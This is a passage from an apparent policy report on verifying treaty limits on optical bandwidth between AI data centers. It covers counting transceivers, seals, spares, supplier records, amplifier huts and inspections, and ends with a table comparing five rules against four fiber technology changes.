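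Power draw is too weak a signal to help verify a cap on installed optics. Nowell and Roberts give a maximum of 30 watts for an 800 Gb/s module of the longer-range ZR+ type. The 120 modules needed at each end for 96 Tb/s would therefore draw at most 3.6 kilowatts, less than a thousandth of a percent of a 1-gigawatt data center's power. Measuring each port separately wouldn't reliably identify these modules either, because a conventional 1.6 Tb/s short-reach module draws 25 to 30 watts.

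The multiplexer is a better place to count transceivers because each one normally connects to its own port. Inspectors can count the cords and seal the empty ports. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) cites as precedents arms-control inspections that counted specific hardware and the tamper-evident seals that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses on nuclear material. An owner could combine the light from several transceivers before it reaches a port, so inspectors would have to trace each cord back to its source.

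A multiplexer with fixed filters could also limit speed. A port that passes only 75 GHz of spectrum would block most of a 200 GBd signal, whatever the transceiver's label or software indicated. A treaty could require such filters on capped links, but owners would then have to replace them to use wider channels, even if the upgraded link stayed under its cap.

### Spares and supply records

Owners need spare transceivers. For a link with 60 at each end, the treaty might allow three spares in a sealed cabinet, which would add at most 5% to the link's capacity if the owner connected them all. Cisco's modules record the age of their lasers, according to Nowell and Roberts, so an inspector could check whether a supposedly unused spare had been running for months.

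Modules that serve other routes are a larger reserve. A data center may have hundreds of coherent transceivers carrying ordinary traffic to other cities, and a technician could reconnect some of them to the capped link for a training run. So the inventory would have to cover every outgoing fiber, as Sarbakysh and Moskvin require an owner to confirm that traffic monitoring covers every connection between machines.

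*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data center, citing the START nuclear treaty as a precedent, and rates the method as highly feasible within two years. The proposal mainly concerns AI chips, but optical modules are much easier to smuggle. Electronic Design's *1.6T Optical Transceiver Links Long-Distance Data Centers* (2026) describes a Marvell module for sites up to 1,000 km apart. One end of the example link needs 60 of these modules, which a person could carry in a backpack. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using cameras to detect tampering with chips. To enforce a link cap, cameras in the few rooms where outgoing fibers end would be more useful than searches at the gate.

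The same report suggests using suppliers' records to find hidden data centers. These records would be relatively easy to collect for transceivers, because Ciena, Cisco and Nokia together make 90% of optical transport sales to cloud providers, according to Fierce Network's *Ciena makes the case for hyper-rail photonics in data center fiber networks*. But the records show who bought a module, not which link it is on. Nowell and Roberts report that Cisco has shipped over 600,000 ports' worth of coherent 400 Gb/s modules. A company would need 480 of these, counting both ends, to carry 96 Tb/s, which is less than 0.1% of the number shipped.

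*FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the FCC was drafting a ban on Chinese transceivers, which make up two thirds of world supply. The final rule left them out, according to *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'* (Kwon, 2026), which notes that American data center builders would have struggled to replace that supply quickly. *FCC新规落地 光模块整机豁免 国产芯片加速突围* (CFi.CN, 2026) adds that the rule, in force since October 13, may still cover chips inside the modules. A link cap should meet less resistance over supply, because it would restrict transceivers on particular routes and leave companies free to buy them for others.

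### Amplifiers along the route

A treaty could limit amplifiers as well as transceivers. Faster wavelengths can use the existing amplifiers, but the L band and extra cores need more of them. Suppose the treaty counted amplifiers separately for each strand, core and band. The example link could still grow from 96 to 384 Tb/s with better transceivers, but it couldn't reach 768 Tb/s by adding the L band. Drafters would have to count the bands and strands each unit serves, because one box can now amplify several of each.

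Amplifiers are harder to move than transceivers because they stand in huts along the route, and a company that wants to light another fiber pair has to equip every hut. Between Wisconsin and Atlanta, that would mean equipping 11 to 22 huts.

Until recently, inspectors could also have estimated a rough upper limit on a link's traffic by counting its huts in satellite images. Figures from Nokia and Ciena imply that older equipment served only four fiber pairs per rack. Ciena's *What is multi-rail* describes a 20 Pb/s link that would have needed 22 huts, apparently grouped at each amplifier location. At 76.8 Tb/s per pair, such a link needs about 260 pairs, so each hut would have served about 12 pairs and 0.9 Pb/s.

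Multi-rail amplifiers, which serve several fiber pairs ("rails") from one unit, make that estimate almost useless. Nokia's *When AI meets line systems* describes a unit less than 5 cm high that serves four pairs, so a full rack serves 160. By Nokia's count, this is 40 times the density of the oldest designs. Ciena fits 128 pairs in a rack, and Cisco advertises an 80% cut in rack space per pair. Ciena's example implies a hut with about three racks, which could now serve 384 to 480 pairs and carry 29 to 37 Pb/s, enough to replace all 22 huts. Fierce Network reports that Ciena also makes versions for older huts, so a company could refit an existing hut without changing how it looks from outside.

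A hut's electricity use would reveal somewhat more. Ciena advertises a 32-fold increase in density and a 75% saving in power. If both figures compare the same equipment, a full rack draws eight times as much power as before. But Ciena also says cooling uses up to 70% of a site's power, so a company could hide part of the increase by installing more efficient cooling.

Inspectors would therefore have to go inside the huts. They could count the strands connected to the amplifiers, and Nokia's units have a built-in monitor that shows which channels contain light, though some of that light may be artificial noise filling unused channels. A visit to a hut exposes no AI chips or customer data, so companies might accept it more readily than a search of a data center. On a route with no branches, inspecting one hut is enough to count the amplified strands between the two sites.

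Hut inspections don't work on single-span links between neighboring AI sites, because these links have amplifiers only at their ends. Gage explains that Ciena uses Raman amplification to lengthen such links. A treaty could count the amplifiers in the data centers instead, but a technician can reach those as easily as the transceivers. Hollow-core fiber puts more links beyond the reach of hut inspections, since the June 2026 trial crossed 206 km without a hut. A limit on amplifiers is therefore useful mainly as an extra check on long routes.

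### Five rules against four technical changes

In the table below, "yes" means that a rule keeps traffic at the original limit after the change if the owner complies and, for upgrade approval, if the regulator also refuses any net increase in capacity. Hollow-core fiber also shortens the delay between sites. Of these rules, only upgrade approval could prevent that, and only if its terms covered cable replacement as well as capacity.

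| Rule | Faster wavelengths | More bands | Multi-core fiber | Hollow-core fiber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strand count | No: the strands stay the same | No: the strands stay the same | No: a strand counts once, however many cores it has | No: each strand can carry more, and can work in both directions |
| Core count | No: the cores stay the same | No: the cores stay the same | Yes: each core counts | No: one core can carry more, and can work in both directions |
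| Bit rate | Yes: the limit applies to the traffic itself | Yes: traffic in every band counts | Yes: traffic in every core counts | Yes: traffic counts in any kind of fiber |
| Upgrade approval | Yes: new transceivers and faster settings need consent | Yes: equipment for new bands needs consent | Yes: a cable that adds capacity needs consent | Yes: a cable that adds capacity needs consent |
| Rated optics | Yes: a faster transceiver uses more of the allowance | Yes: new bands need more transceivers, which count | Yes: extra cores need more transceivers, which count | Yes: better fiber can't raise a transceiver above its rating |
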